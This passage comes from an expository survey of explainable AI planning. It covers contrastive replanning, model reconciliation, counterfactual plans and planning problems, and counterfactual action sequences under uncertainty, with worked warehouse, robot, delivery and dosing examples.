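Preconditions make it hard to change one part of a plan without affecting the rest. We could raise our applicant's income from 30 to 50 in the bank's formula without changing savings, but if a robot skips an early action, later ones may become impossible. The person asking may also understand the task differently from the robot. If a rescue robot takes a detour because rubble blocks a corridor, a commander with an old map of the building will think the plan is bad, even if the robot planned well.

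### What a planner should be able to answer

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, list six questions for planners and discuss what would count as an answer to each.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | A later action that this one makes possible |
| Why didn't you do something else, which I would have done? | A flaw in a plan that includes the alternative, or evidence that such a plan is no better |
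| Why is your plan cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine? | A comparison of the two plans by the measure the user cares about |
| Why can't you do that? | An unmet precondition, or evidence that the goal would become unreachable |
| Why do I need to replan now? | Something the plan relies on that is no longer true |
| Why don't I need to replan now? | A reason why a surprising event does no harm, or why it fits the plan after all |

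They reject "because it got me closer to the goal" as an answer to the first question because it states the obvious. A useful answer may refer to something much later in the plan. In one of their examples, a planner for an electricity network reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare the network for peak demand in the evening, when the load will be too heavy to reconfigure it. In a short plan, where anyone can see what each action is for, "why did you do that?" more often means "I would have done something else".

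Explaining why something can't happen is especially hard when the planner finds no plan. As *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out, either the task has no solution or the planner has reached its limits and can't determine whether there is one. Even a proof that no plan exists may involve an exhaustive search, which Fox and colleagues consider extremely difficult to turn into a short argument.

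### Planning again with the foil

To explain why a planner didn't choose an action, Fox and colleagues suggest following the plan up to the point where the user disagrees, inserting the user's action and planning again from there. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea into a method that covers seven types of question.

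The researchers first collected 168 questions from 15 people about plans for three different tasks. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and they classed 151 questions as contrastive and relevant to the plan. The largest group, with 75 questions, was "Why is action A used in the plan, rather than not being used?" But one can add "rather than not" to almost any question about why an agent did something. The study therefore shows that people ask about particular actions, but it is weaker evidence that they have a specific alternative in mind.

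The researchers' main example is a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. Jerry starts at shelf 3 with pallet 1, which has to go to shelf 6. Tom starts at shelf 5. Pallet 2 is at shelf 6 and has to go to shelf 1. A robot must set up a shelf before either robot can unload there, and it can't do this while carrying a pallet. Only one robot can be at a shelf at a time. The best plan is the one that takes the least time.

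In the cheapest plan, Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1 and moves out of the way, while Jerry carries both pallets. Jerry's actions, in minutes, are:

load pallet 1 (2) + travel to shelf 6 (9) + unload (1.5) + load pallet 2 (2) + travel to shelf 1 (4) + unload (1.5) = 20

A user sees that Tom visits shelf 6 early on and asks why it doesn't load pallet 2. The method then works as follows:

1. Turn the question into a constraint. Here, the plan must include Tom loading pallet 2 at shelf 6.
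2. Write the constraint into the task. The program adds a new fact that only this action can make true, and makes the fact part of the goal. (To forbid an action, it adds a fact that is true at the start, that the goal requires and that the action would make false.)
3. Give the altered task to the same planner.
4. Check that the new plan also solves the original task.
5. Show both plans side by side. The user can then add another constraint or go back and try a different one.

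In the new plan, Tom sets up both shelves, returns for pallet 2 and takes it to shelf 1. Jerry has to wait at shelf 5 until Tom has left shelf 6 and arrived at shelf 1:

Tom travels to shelf 6 (3) + sets it up (1) + travels to shelf 1 (4) + sets it up (1) + returns (4) + loads pallet 2 (2) + travels to shelf 1 (4) + Jerry travels to shelf 6 (3) + unloads pallet 1 (1.5) = 23.5

The user's suggestion works, but it takes three and a half minutes longer. In a stricter version of the question, Tom must load pallet 2 at the moment when it would have set up shelf 6. Both robots are then holding pallets, no shelf is ready, and neither robot can set one up, so they can't reach the goal.

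A planner can also satisfy a constraint without doing anything useful. When the question was why Tom didn't set up shelf 4, the new plan had Tom set it up, but nobody used it. Krarup and colleagues tried requiring the action to contribute to the goal. The planner then had Tom put pallet 1 down on shelf 4 and pick it up again, which lengthened the plan to 29 minutes. Fox and colleagues had foreseen a similar problem, in which the planner undoes the user's action and goes back to its original plan.

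### How well replanning works

Krarup and colleagues tested the method on 840 automatically generated questions about 12 standard planning tasks. Adding a constraint usually made little difference to planning time, with a median increase of less than four seconds on every task. The planner failed to find a plan for 86 questions within the time limit, which was three minutes for most tasks. Nobody knows whether plans exist for those 86, so a user who asked one of them wouldn't learn whether the alternative was impossible or the planner needed more time.

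On many of the harder tasks, the constrained plan was better than the original. This can happen because planners often stop at a plan that is good enough. The correct answer to "why not B?" is then that B would have been better, and the user gets an improved plan.

The researchers also asked 20 volunteers to use the system to understand the warehouse plan. All of them could ask questions and see the new plans, but only half saw the differences and costs highlighted. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, appears to have been calculated as if each questionnaire answer came from a different person. Because both groups had replanning, the experiment tested only the effect of highlighting. It also measured satisfaction, which was a poor guide to understanding in the insulin experiment.

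Some participants wanted reasons as well as a second plan. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else". The comparison shows that Tom's help would add three and a half minutes, but the user has to notice that Jerry spends much of the plan waiting.

The method also needs the user to supply a foil, though the foil can be partial. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), someone who asks why an action isn't in the plan is comparing the plan with every plan that includes that action. But someone who asks "why this plan?" is comparing it with all other plans, so the program has no constraint to add. Krarup and colleagues suggest that users without a specific alternative can explore by trying constraints, though this takes time and some idea of what to try.

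### Correcting the user's model

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced model reconciliation, in which an agent explains a plan by correcting the differences between its own model of the task and the user's. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), this approach starts from the question "Why this plan?"

Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. To take a block elsewhere, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know the robot may fall would leave out the tucking. If this user asked why the robot tucks in its arm rather than not doing so, Krarup and colleagues' method would forbid the action and find no plan. The user would learn that tucking is necessary but not why.

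Chakraborti and colleagues instead look for the smallest set of corrections to the user's model after which

cost of the robot's plan = cost of the cheapest plan

with both costs calculated in the corrected model. This resembles the search for a nearest counterfactual, except that it changes the user's beliefs about the task until the robot's plan comes out best.

Suppose each action costs 1. The robot's plan costs 4, but in the user's model a plan without tucking costs only 3. The user is missing three facts:

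- The robot can move only with its arm tucked in.
- The robot can move only with its torso lowered.
- Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso.

The program tries these corrections one at a time, then in pairs, and so on, finding the optimal plan after each attempt. The first fact is enough by itself, because it makes the three-action plan fail and leaves no plan better than the robot's. The second fact alone would make things worse, because the user would think the robot had forgotten to lower its torso.

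This also means the shortest explanation can stop working. If the user hears the first fact now and the second next week, the plan will again seem wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second type of explanation, which stays valid whatever else the user later learns about the robot's model. In this example, it consists of the second and third facts.

They tested both types of explanation on standard planning tasks after removing parts of the model to imitate an uninformed user. On four block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, the shortest explanation needed two or three corrections and the lasting one needed three to five. On four delivery problems with five differences, the shortest explanation needed four or five corrections. Search time grew quickly with the number of differences. For one block-stacking problem, it rose from 18 seconds with three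 differences to almost two hours with ten.

Each correction has to agree with the robot's own model. Otherwise, the robot could make its plan look good by telling the user something false, which Chakraborti and colleagues say may raise significant ethical concerns.

### Model reconciliation with people

An experimental follow-up with the same main title, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), used a simulated search-and-rescue mission. In the first study, participants played the robot and explained its routes by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve people only had to show that each route was possible and the best available, and they mostly listed every difference between the maps. Another ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most gave the smallest sufficient set of corrections. People produced the kind of explanation the algorithm searches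 for, but mainly when asked to be brief. Many in the first group also added written comments, and they were less sure that corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best possible. They earned points for correct judgments and lost points for wrong ones, with a small deduction for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly. However, everyone could ask for one, so the study had no control group without access to explanations.

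The robot sometimes took a route that was also the best on the participant's own map. Model reconciliation has nothing to correct in this case, yet participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of working out the best route. The 2017 method assumes that the user can find the best plan as well as the planner can.

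The warehouse example shows why this assumption matters. A user could know every rule and travel time and still not see that Tom would block Jerry's way. Model reconciliation would then have nothing to correct, because the user's model would already match the planner's, but replanning with the foil would show the delay. In the Fetch example, by contrast, the user reasons correctly from an incomplete model.

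Taking the route the user expects avoids the need for corrections, but that route can have a higher cost. In the second study, the robot's best routes cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections, while the routes that looked best on the participant's map cost 16. Compromise routes cost 8.5 and needed one correction.

### Using foils to find out what the user knows

Model reconciliation in this form requires the agent to know the user's model, which is rarely available. In *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) assume that the user has a simplified version of the agent's model, with some facts missing, but that the agent doesn't know which facts those are. They use the foil to narrow down what the user's model could be.

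Suppose a rover on Mars returns to its lander to recharge before taking a rock sample, and the operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The rover needs a battery level above 75% to take the sample. An operator who knew this would not have suggested the direct route, so the program can rule out every version of the operator's model that includes the requirement. It then looks for the smallest addition that would make the direct route fail in all the remaining versions. Here it only has to explain the 75% requirement, and can leave out the rover's other battery limits and its storage space.

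The foil also shows how much detail the user can handle. In one demonstration, a robot puts away groceries but asks a person to place a jar of sugar on a high shelf. A user with no technical knowledge asks why the robot doesn't do this itself and is told that it can't reach. An expert suggests a particular grip on the lower part of the jar and is told that the gripper would hit the table.

On benchmark problems based on the rover with one foil each, the explanations contained on average fewer than four of the about 169 model corrections the program could have given. With four foils, the average rose to about 11. Sreedharan and colleagues didn't test whether people found these explanations easier to understand.

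A foil shortens the explanation because the program has to address only one alternative instead of every other plan. But their method explains only why a foil would fail, so it doesn't help the warehouse user, whose alternative would work but take longer. It also assumes that the user's model is incomplete but contains no mistakes, so it doesn't cover a commander who believes a blocked corridor is open.

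Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, handle uncertainty about the user differently. Their program assigns weights to the statements in the user's model and looks for an explanation that makes the agent's conclusion more probable in that model while conflicting with it as little as possible. This removes the need for exact knowledge of what the user believes, but the method still needs a source for the weights, such as past interactions.

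They also point out that model reconciliation treats the agent's model as correct. If a rescue robot has wrongly recorded a corridor as blocked, the smallest correction to the commander's model that justifies the detour would replace a true belief with a false one. Replanning also uses the agent's model, but Krarup and colleagues allow for a user who looks at the alternatives, decides the planner's model is wrong and keeps their own plan.

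## Counterfactual plans and counterfactual planning problems

When a planner tries out a user's suggestion, the new plan normally has to reach the same goal as the old one, whereas a counterfactual explanation has to lead to a different outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, Belle (2025) looks for the nearest plan with the opposite result. Gigante and colleagues instead look for a small change to the planning problem, such as to where a driver starts or what an action requires.

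### A plan with the opposite outcome

Suppose an agent can carry out a plan δ, and a statement φ is true afterwards. Belle defines a counterfactual explanation as another plan, δ′, that the agent can also carry out, that makes φ false, and that is as close to δ as possible. Belle calls φ the goal but concedes that the word is slightly misleading because nobody has to want φ. If a plan ends with a bank refusing a loan, φ is the refusal, and the explanation is a similar plan that ends with an approval.

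The definition closely follows the one for classifiers, except that the agent must be able to carry out δ′. Belle's examples involve a robot that handles objects under these rules:

| Action | The robot can do it if | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | it is holding nothing | it holds the object |
| Drop an object | it is holding the object | it no longer holds the object, which breaks if fragile |
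| Quench an object (cool it rapidly) | it is holding the object | the object becomes fragile for good |
| Repair an object | it is holding the object and the object is broken | the object is no longer broken |

Belle writes the rules in a version of the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about what is true after a sequence of actions. For each property that can change, one rule lists everything that changes it, and otherwise the property stays the same. The starting facts may be incomplete, in which case a counterfactual plan has to work in every situation consistent with them.

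Belle labels the objects c, d and h, but we can call them a vase, a bowl and a hammer. The vase and the bowl are made of glass, and everything made of glass is fragile. The hammer is neither made of glass nor fragile.

If the robot picks up the hammer and drops it, the hammer survives. The nearest plan that breaks it is to pick it up, quench it and drop it. No shorter plan would break the hammer, and neither would any other plan with three actions. (The example only works if the hammer starts out unbroken, which the printed facts don't state.)

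### Measuring the distance between plans

Action costs would be a natural basis for the distance, but Belle explores measures that don't require assigning a number to each action. The first is the difference in length between the two plans, and the second is the difference in how many kinds of property they affect. Under the second measure, for instance, picking up and dropping the hammer affects what the robot is holding and what is broken, while quenching also affects what is fragile, so the distance is 1. The third option is to minimise both differences together, though Belle doesn't say how to weigh one against the other.

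Measuring the distance between plans by length alone gives the wrong answer in an example Belle uses to illustrate that measure. The robot picks up a vase, drops it and repairs it, so the vase ends up unbroken. Belle gives "pick up, drop" as the nearest plan that leaves the vase broken. It has two actions instead of three, so its distance is 1. But "pick up, drop, pick up" also leaves the vase broken, and it has three actions, so its distance is 0 and it is nearer than Belle's plan.

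The robot couldn't have carried out the original plan, because it can only repair something it is holding, and it has just dropped the vase. In the corrected plan, "pick up, drop, pick up, repair", it picks the vase up again before the repair. The table compares this plan with four plans that leave the vase broken. It also includes edit distance, which Belle doesn't use. This is the smallest number of actions we have to insert, delete or replace to turn one plan into the other.

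| Plan that leaves the vase broken | Difference in length | Difference in properties | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up vase, drop vase | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick up vase, drop vase, pick up vase | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pick up vase, drop vase, pick up vase, drop vase | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pick up bowl, drop bowl, pick up vase, drop vase | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Belle introduced the combined measure to exclude plans with irrelevant actions. It does so in the hammer example, where breaking the bowl first would make the plan longer. But it can't exclude the plan in the last row, which breaks the bowl for no reason and still has a distance of 0 on both of Belle's basic measures. Each of these measures reduces every plan to a single number and compares the numbers, so two plans with no actions in common can have a distance of 0.

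Edit distance, which compares actions, ranks the plan with the bowl last and ties skipping the repair with dropping the vase again. Most people would probably prefer skipping the repair as an explanation, since "if the robot hadn't repaired the vase, it would still be broken" mentions only something the robot did. In Belle's example as printed, the published answer and the plan that undercut it also tie, each with an edit distance of 1.

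### Whether diversity carries over

Belle also defines sets of several explanations, citing DiCE, a program that searches for diverse counterfactuals. The user chooses a property and a maximum distance, k. A set of plans counts as diverse if each plan reverses the outcome, makes the chosen property true and lies within k of the original. This definition filters the plans but doesn't require them to differ from one another. DiCE's formula has no such filter, but its determinant rewards sets whose members differ.

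(Belle's example of the filter contains a slip. The original goal is that something is unbroken, so its opposite is that everything is broken, but the plan that Belle gives breaks only the vase.)

Belle doesn't apply DiCE's determinant to plans, but we can do so by hand. Suppose the vase, bowl and hammer all start unbroken, the original plan is to pick up the hammer and drop it, and the new outcome is that at least one of the three is broken. As the chosen property we can use one of Belle's, that something is made of glass, which is always true here. Now compare two sets of plans:

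- **Hammer only:** the robot picks up the hammer, quenches it and drops it; does the same but quenches it twice; or does the same but picks it up again at the end.
- **Three objects:** the robot picks up, quenches and drops the hammer; picks up and drops the vase; or picks up and drops the bowl.

Every plan in both sets is within edit distance 2 of the original, so both sets are diverse by Belle's definition with k = 2. To compute the determinant, we convert the distance between each pair of plans into a similarity of 1/(1 + distance), as DiCE does. The last row of the table uses a distance based on shared actions, which is 0 for two plans with the same actions and 1 for two plans with none in common.

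| Distance between plans | Determinant, hammer only | Determinant, three objects |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Edit distance divided by the length of the longer plan | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions not in common | 0 | 0.50 |

The determinant is higher for the more varied set under all three distances, so DiCE's idea can work for plans. But plain edit distance separates the sets poorly, and the problem gets worse as plans get longer. Two plans of 50 actions that differ in ten places would have a similarity of only 1/11 and a determinant of 0.99, even though four fifths of their actions match. Dividing the distance by plan length corrects this.

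All three distances treat dropping the vase and dropping the bowl as completely different plans. Someone who wants to know how things get broken might consider them the same plan, namely "drop something made of glass".

### When two plans count as different

Researchers in diverse planning, which looks for several different plans for the same task, have studied this problem for longer. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) compares measures of plan similarity on a task in which hoists and trucks move crates between depots. Two of the plans have the same 15 steps, except that one uses the first truck and the other uses the second. The table shows how similar these two plans are by each measure, where 1 means identical.

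| What the measure compares | Similarity |
|---|---|
| When the plan achieves each part of the goal | 1 |
| The states the plan passes through | 0.79 |
| The actions in the plan | 0.25 |
| Groups of actions that depend on one another | 0.14 |
| Whether one plan contains all of the other's actions | 0 |

The score for actions is low because nine of the 15 steps mention the truck, so only six of the 24 different actions appear in both plans.

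The same measure, which compares the actions in two plans, can also be wrong in the opposite direction because it ignores order and repetition. In another pair of plans for this task, the robot hoist puts one crate in its final position either at step 10 or at the very end. Both plans use the same actions, so the measure treats them as identical. It would also treat three of the four plans in our table for the broken vase as identical. Abdelwahed and colleagues introduced the measure based on when each part of the goal is achieved, which does distinguish the two crate plans.

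Other measures use causal links to compare why actions are in each plan. A causal link connects an action that makes something true to a later action that needs it. In an example from *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011), two plans have four distinct actions between them and share two, so their distance based on actions is 0.5. Their distance based on causal links is slightly greater, 4/7, because the actions that differ also play different roles.

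A distance between plans that compares their states has to handle plans of different lengths. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), which measures how far a robot's plan is from what a person would expect, compares the states step by step until the shorter plan ends, then counts each remaining step as the greatest possible difference. Adding one harmless action at the start could therefore make two otherwise identical plans look different at many steps, even though their edit distance would be 1.

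*Behaviour Planning* (2024) argues that a single distance between plans leaves out too much detail, so it instead counts how many kinds of behaviour a set of plans contains. This suits the example of the broken objects, where we could treat "break something made of glass" as one kind and "make something fragile and break it" as another.

For counterfactual plans, it may be best to measure closeness and diversity differently. Edit distance can measure closeness because it shows how much of the original plan would have to change. Diversity depends on which differences the user cares about, and a program can't tell that from the plans alone. For example, the choice of truck matters to someone whose first truck has broken down, but hardly matters to someone asking why deliveries are late.

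### When the robot doesn't know enough

Belle also extends these explanations from what happens in the world to what the agent knows. An agent knows something if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. The robot knows that the vase is made of glass, but it doesn't know what the bowl is made of. If it picks up the bowl and drops it, the bowl breaks, but the robot doesn't know that the bowl has broken.

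In these versions, the user knows the truth and helps the agent reach its goal. In model reconciliation, the agent usually corrects the user instead. The table shows what Belle's explanations would contain. In the last two rows, quenching works only on metal, and the robot doesn't know that the hammer is metal.

| Goal | What is missing | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Know that the bowl is broken | an action | Check whether the bowl is glass before dropping it |
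| Know that the bowl is broken | a fact | The bowl is made of glass |
| Break the hammer and know it | an action and a fact | Quench the hammer before dropping it; it is metal |
| The same, but the robot believes the hammer isn't metal | an action and a fact, with a false belief in the way | The same, and give up the false belief |

The first two rows solve the same problem in different ways. The check changes nothing about the bowl, but without it the robot can't conclude that the bowl broke. Belle suggests adding facts only when no extra check would be enough, which avoids telling the agent things it could have found out. If several checks would work, the shortest plan is preferable.

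An agent can also believe something true but too vague. Suppose the robot believes that either the hammer or the bowl is metal. It still can't be sure it can quench the hammer, so it needs the same explanation as in the third row. If the robot only has to think the hammer might break, the extra action is enough and the user needn't mention metal.

These examples have small errors too. The rules list every action the robot can take but leave out checking for glass, so strictly speaking the robot can never do it. In another example, the robot again repairs the vase straight after dropping it. Both errors are easy to correct, and neither affects the definitions.

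Belle gives no algorithm for finding these explanations and suggests adapting existing planners that reason about beliefs. The definitions also leave a practical problem open because they require the user to know the truth. In the loan example, the user would have to know both the bank's rule and the applicant's real circumstances.

### Changing the problem

Belle's search looks for the nearest alternative to an existing plan, so it can't start when a problem has no plan. In an example from Gigante and colleagues, a truck is at a depot with some meat and some coffee. The meat has to go to a butchery and the coffee to a coffee shop. The driver is at the coffee shop and can't reach the truck because nobody can walk along the roads, so no plan exists.

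If the driver had been at the depot, a plan would have existed: load both items, drive to the butchery, unload the meat, drive to the coffee shop and unload the coffee. Gigante and colleagues call the changed problem a counterfactual scenario. They define two types:

- An existential scenario is the smallest change to the problem after which at least one valid plan has a property the user wants.
- A universal scenario is the smallest change after which every valid plan has that property, and at least one valid plan exists.

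The user states the property in LTL on finite traces, which extends ordinary logic with words such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". For example, the user might require that whenever the truck has made both deliveries, it eventually returns to the depot. Some plans already do this when the driver starts at the depot, so the original problem serves as the existential scenario. Other plans end with the truck at the coffee shop, so for the universal scenario Gigante and colleagues make the truck's return to the depot part of the goal.

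In another example, the user wants a plan in which the truck visits the coffee shop first and then drives straight to the butchery. There is no road in that direction, so the example changes what the driving action requires. The example has two problems as printed. The formula requires the truck to be at the butchery one step after it reaches the coffee shop, which leaves no time to unload the coffee. The new driving requirement, which is meant to be weaker, also still includes the missing road. A corrected version would allow time for unloading and let the truck make that one trip without a road.

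That correction also shows why scenarios have to be plausible. A truck can't drive where there is no road, although a planner could easily add the exception. Gigante and colleagues let the user rule out implausible changes by adding conditions to the property. They don't consider changes to the effects of actions, partly because adding the goal to the effects of the first action would be too easy.

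### Counting the changes

The size of a change depends on how we describe the problem. Gigante and colleagues measure a change to the starting situation by counting the facts that switch between true and false. Moving the driver takes two switches, because "the driver is at the coffee shop" becomes false and "the driver is at the depot" becomes true. A search for the smallest change would make only the second switch, which would put the driver in both places at once. Adding the condition that everyone is in only one place prevents this.

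For goals and the requirements of actions, the size of a change is the number of complete combinations of facts it adds or removes, so a simple change can count as a very large one. Leaving out the roads, the delivery example has 14 facts: 12 for whether each of four things is in each of three places, and two for whether each of two items is in the truck. Adding "the truck is at the depot" to the goal removes 2,048 combinations, most of which could never occur. The only two that matter are those in which the goods are in place and the truck and driver are both at the butchery or both at the coffee shop. Removing just those two would have the same effect on the possible plans, so that is the nearest universal scenario, much nearer than the version a person would write.

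The count can also make an unhelpful change look very small. If we may change only the goal, and we only want some plan to exist, we can always add the starting situation to the situations that count as success. The driver is still stranded at the coffee shop, but doing nothing is now a valid plan. More generally, an existential scenario that changes the goal never needs more than one addition, because we can take any plan with the desired property and count its final situation as success. To get a useful answer, the user has to say which goals would be acceptable.

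### Why most cases are as hard as planning

Gigante and colleagues study how hard it is to decide whether a scenario with a given property exists within K changes of the original. The changes can be to the starting situation, the goal or the requirements of actions, and the property can apply to one plan or to all of them, which makes six cases. Five are PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether a planning problem has a plan. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long that takes.

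None of the six cases can be easier than planning in general. If we set the budget to 0 and ask for a property that every plan has, the question becomes whether the original problem has a plan.

To show that five cases need no more than polynomial memory, Gigante and colleagues describe a procedure for each kind of change:

- **Starting situation.** The program goes through every alternative within the budget and checks whether one plan, or every plan, has the property. There may be exponentially many alternatives, but the program can reuse the same memory for each.
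- **Goal, one plan.** The program first checks whether the original goal already works. If not, it looks for any plan with the property, wherever it ends, and adds that end point to the goal.
- **Goal, every plan.** Any end point that a plan without the property can reach has to go. The program counts these end points without storing them and compares the total with the budget. It also checks that a valid plan would remain, adding a new end point if necessary and affordable.
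- **Requirements, one plan.** The program gives every action a copy that has no requirements but costs 1 each time the plan uses it. The cheapest plan with the property then shows how many exceptions the original requirements need.

The sixth case changes the requirements of actions so that every plan has the property. Counting isn't enough here because the choices of which steps to block affect one another. Restricting the goal can exclude an unwanted plan only by removing its end point. Changing the requirements of actions can block the plan at any of its steps, but this may also stop other plans, including good ones.

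The procedure for this case guesses a set of changes, which may be exponentially long, and then checks the result, so the problem is in NEXP^NP. NEXP contains problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly. The "NP" means that the computer also gets instant answers to a certain type of hard question, such as whether a logical formula can be true. NEXP^NP is only an upper limit. Gigante and colleagues haven't proved that the sixth case is harder than the others, so someone may still find a method that needs only polynomial memory.

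They conclude that finding a scenario is often only as hard as finding a plan, and that this shows their approach is practical. The first claim is true of the complexity class, but the running times could be very different. With the delivery example's 14 facts and at most two changes, the procedure for starting situations may have to check 106 of them, including the original. With 100 facts and at most four changes, it may have to check about four million, and each check is a hard planning problem. A good algorithm would skip most of these checks, but the complexity result doesn't provide one.

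### Programs that change planning problems

Gigante and colleagues leave practical algorithms to future work, but other researchers have built related systems. In May 2025, a team from Linköping University won the explainability part of a competition organised by Airbus on storing aircraft parts that arrive on its Beluga cargo planes. According to the Swedish research programme WASP, the team's system generated hypothetical scenarios to highlight important features of the real problem, and a language model then explained them to engineers. The team described the work in a workshop paper, *Explainable Planning via Counterfactual Task Analysis for the Beluga Challenge and Beyond* (Gestrin, Söderholm and colleagues, 2025).

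*Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) surveys methods that change part of a planning task, though often for reasons other than explanation. For instance, if a truck has used more fuel than expected, its goal could change to delivering only one of its two packages, or to leaving both partway. One method chooses a new goal by weighing its distance from the original, its fit with what the agent has already done, and the cost of reaching it.

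The survey finds that very few systems can change more than one part of a task, and that most can't compare different types of change, such as building a new road and accepting a different destination. The general definition by Gigante and colleagues would allow combining different types of change, but their complexity results cover each type separately. The survey mentions neither their work nor Belle's, which suggests that researchers who study explanation and those who study changes to planning tasks have had little contact.

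Repairing a faulty description of a task is a closely related problem. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses language models to make the repairs, given examples of plans that should work and plans that shouldn't. Gigante and colleagues ask for a general property instead of particular plans. They note that repairing a task to fit given plans is typically NP-complete, which is probably easier than PSPACE-complete. The repair is easier because the plans are already given and don't have to be searched for.

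The closest related work from 2026 is *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026). Its programs search for the smallest set of changes to an agent's actions that stops the agent from reaching an unwanted situation. As in the difficult sixth case, the changes must block every bad plan at once. In the paper's example, a procedure for approving applications can both approve an application and escalate it because of concerns about the client. One solution is to allow approval only when the client is safe.

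Several methods were tested on 90 tasks, with half an hour for each. The fastest method finds the part of the unwanted situation that the fewest actions can bring about, and removes it from the effects of those actions. It succeeded on all 90 tasks, but on the 40 artificial ones it made 48% more changes than necessary on average. Another method considers single changes first, then pairs, and so on. It uses a planner to find a plan that leads to the unwanted situation, and tries only changes that would block that plan. This method is guaranteed to find the smallest set of changes if it finishes, but it finished only 42 tasks.

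Some of the solutions were absurd. In a block-stacking task, one allowed an action only if a block was on top of itself, so the robot could never take that action. Pozanco and colleagues suggest limiting which changes the program may make. Their definition also doesn't require the system to remain useful. In the approval example, the program could prevent applications from being both approved and escalated by removing the approval from the effects of approving an application, so that no application would ever be approved.

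## Counterfactual action sequences when outcomes are uncertain

In the last two sections, the outcome of each action was known in advance, but a doctor usually knows only how likely a treatment is to work. If a patient stays ill after a low dose and we ask what would have happened with a high dose, the patient might recover in the counterfactual because of the higher dose or just because of better luck. Anyone giving the explanation therefore has to state whether it holds luck fixed.

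### Keeping the patient's luck

Suppose a doctor chooses a low or a high dose each day. The table shows the chance that the patient will be well the next day. The high dose has side effects, so it is a bad choice for someone who is already well.

| Today | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 40% | 70% |
| Well | 80% | 50% |

The patient is ill on Monday, gets a low dose that day and on Tuesday, and is still ill on Tuesday and Wednesday. This record of states and actions is an episode. If we score it by the number of well days after Monday, it scores 0.

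If the doctor had given a high dose on Monday, the patient could have expected 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.38 well days, according to the table. The same calculation for the two low doses the patient actually received gives 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96. Most of the apparent improvement from 0 to 1.38 therefore comes from drawing the random outcomes again rather than from changing the dose.

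A causal counterfactual keeps the luck of the original episode. We can represent each day's luck as a hidden number between 0 and 1. The patient is well the next day if that number is below the chance in the table. The patient was ill after Monday's low dose, so Monday's number was above 0.4. A high dose would have worked if the number was also below 0.7, and half of the range from 0.4 to 1 is below 0.7. So for this patient, the high dose would have had a 50% chance of working, not 70%.

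Tuesday's number was above 0.4 too, which gives these chances of being well on Wednesday:

| Tuesday | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0 | 1/2 |
| Well | 2/3 | 1/6 |

These are Pearl's three steps again, with luck as the background factor.

### Changing at most k actions

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, used this approach to explain whole episodes. Their method looks for the action sequence with the best expected score among those that differ from the factual sequence in at most k actions. The limit k keeps the counterfactual close to the factual sequence, just as a distance function keeps a classifier's counterfactual close to the original input.

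Nobody can be sure where the first change would have led, so the method produces a policy that depends on the day, the patient's state and the number of changes left. It finds this policy by dynamic programming, which starts at the end and works backwards:

1. For the last decision, calculate the best expected score in each state, with and without a change left.
2. Go back one decision. For each action, add its immediate reward to the average of the scores already calculated for the states it could lead to. An action that differs from the factual one uses up a change.
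3. Repeat until the first decision.

The last decision for our patient is on Tuesday. With no changes left, the doctor has to give a low dose, which is worth 2/3 if the patient is well and 0 if the patient is ill. With one change left, the doctor can switch to a high dose if the patient is ill, which raises the value from 0 to 1/2.

Suppose k = 1 on Monday. Keeping the low dose leaves the patient ill on Tuesday with one change left, for an expected score of 1/2. Switching to the high dose gives a 50% chance that the patient is well on Tuesday, with an expected score of 1 + 2/3, and a 50% chance that the patient is ill with no changes left, with an expected score of 0. The average is 5/6, so the explanation is "with a high dose on Monday, the patient could have expected 0.83 well days". With k = 2, the expected score rises to 1.08 and the explanation branches, with a high dose on Monday and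 another on Tuesday only if the patient was still ill.

Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the result is best on average, although they describe it as the optimal explanation however the counterfactual episode turns out. With k = 1, there is a 25% chance that a high dose would have failed for our patient on Monday and worked on Tuesday. In that case, changing Tuesday's dose would have been better. The doctor can't know whether this was the case, even afterwards.

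### More than two outcomes

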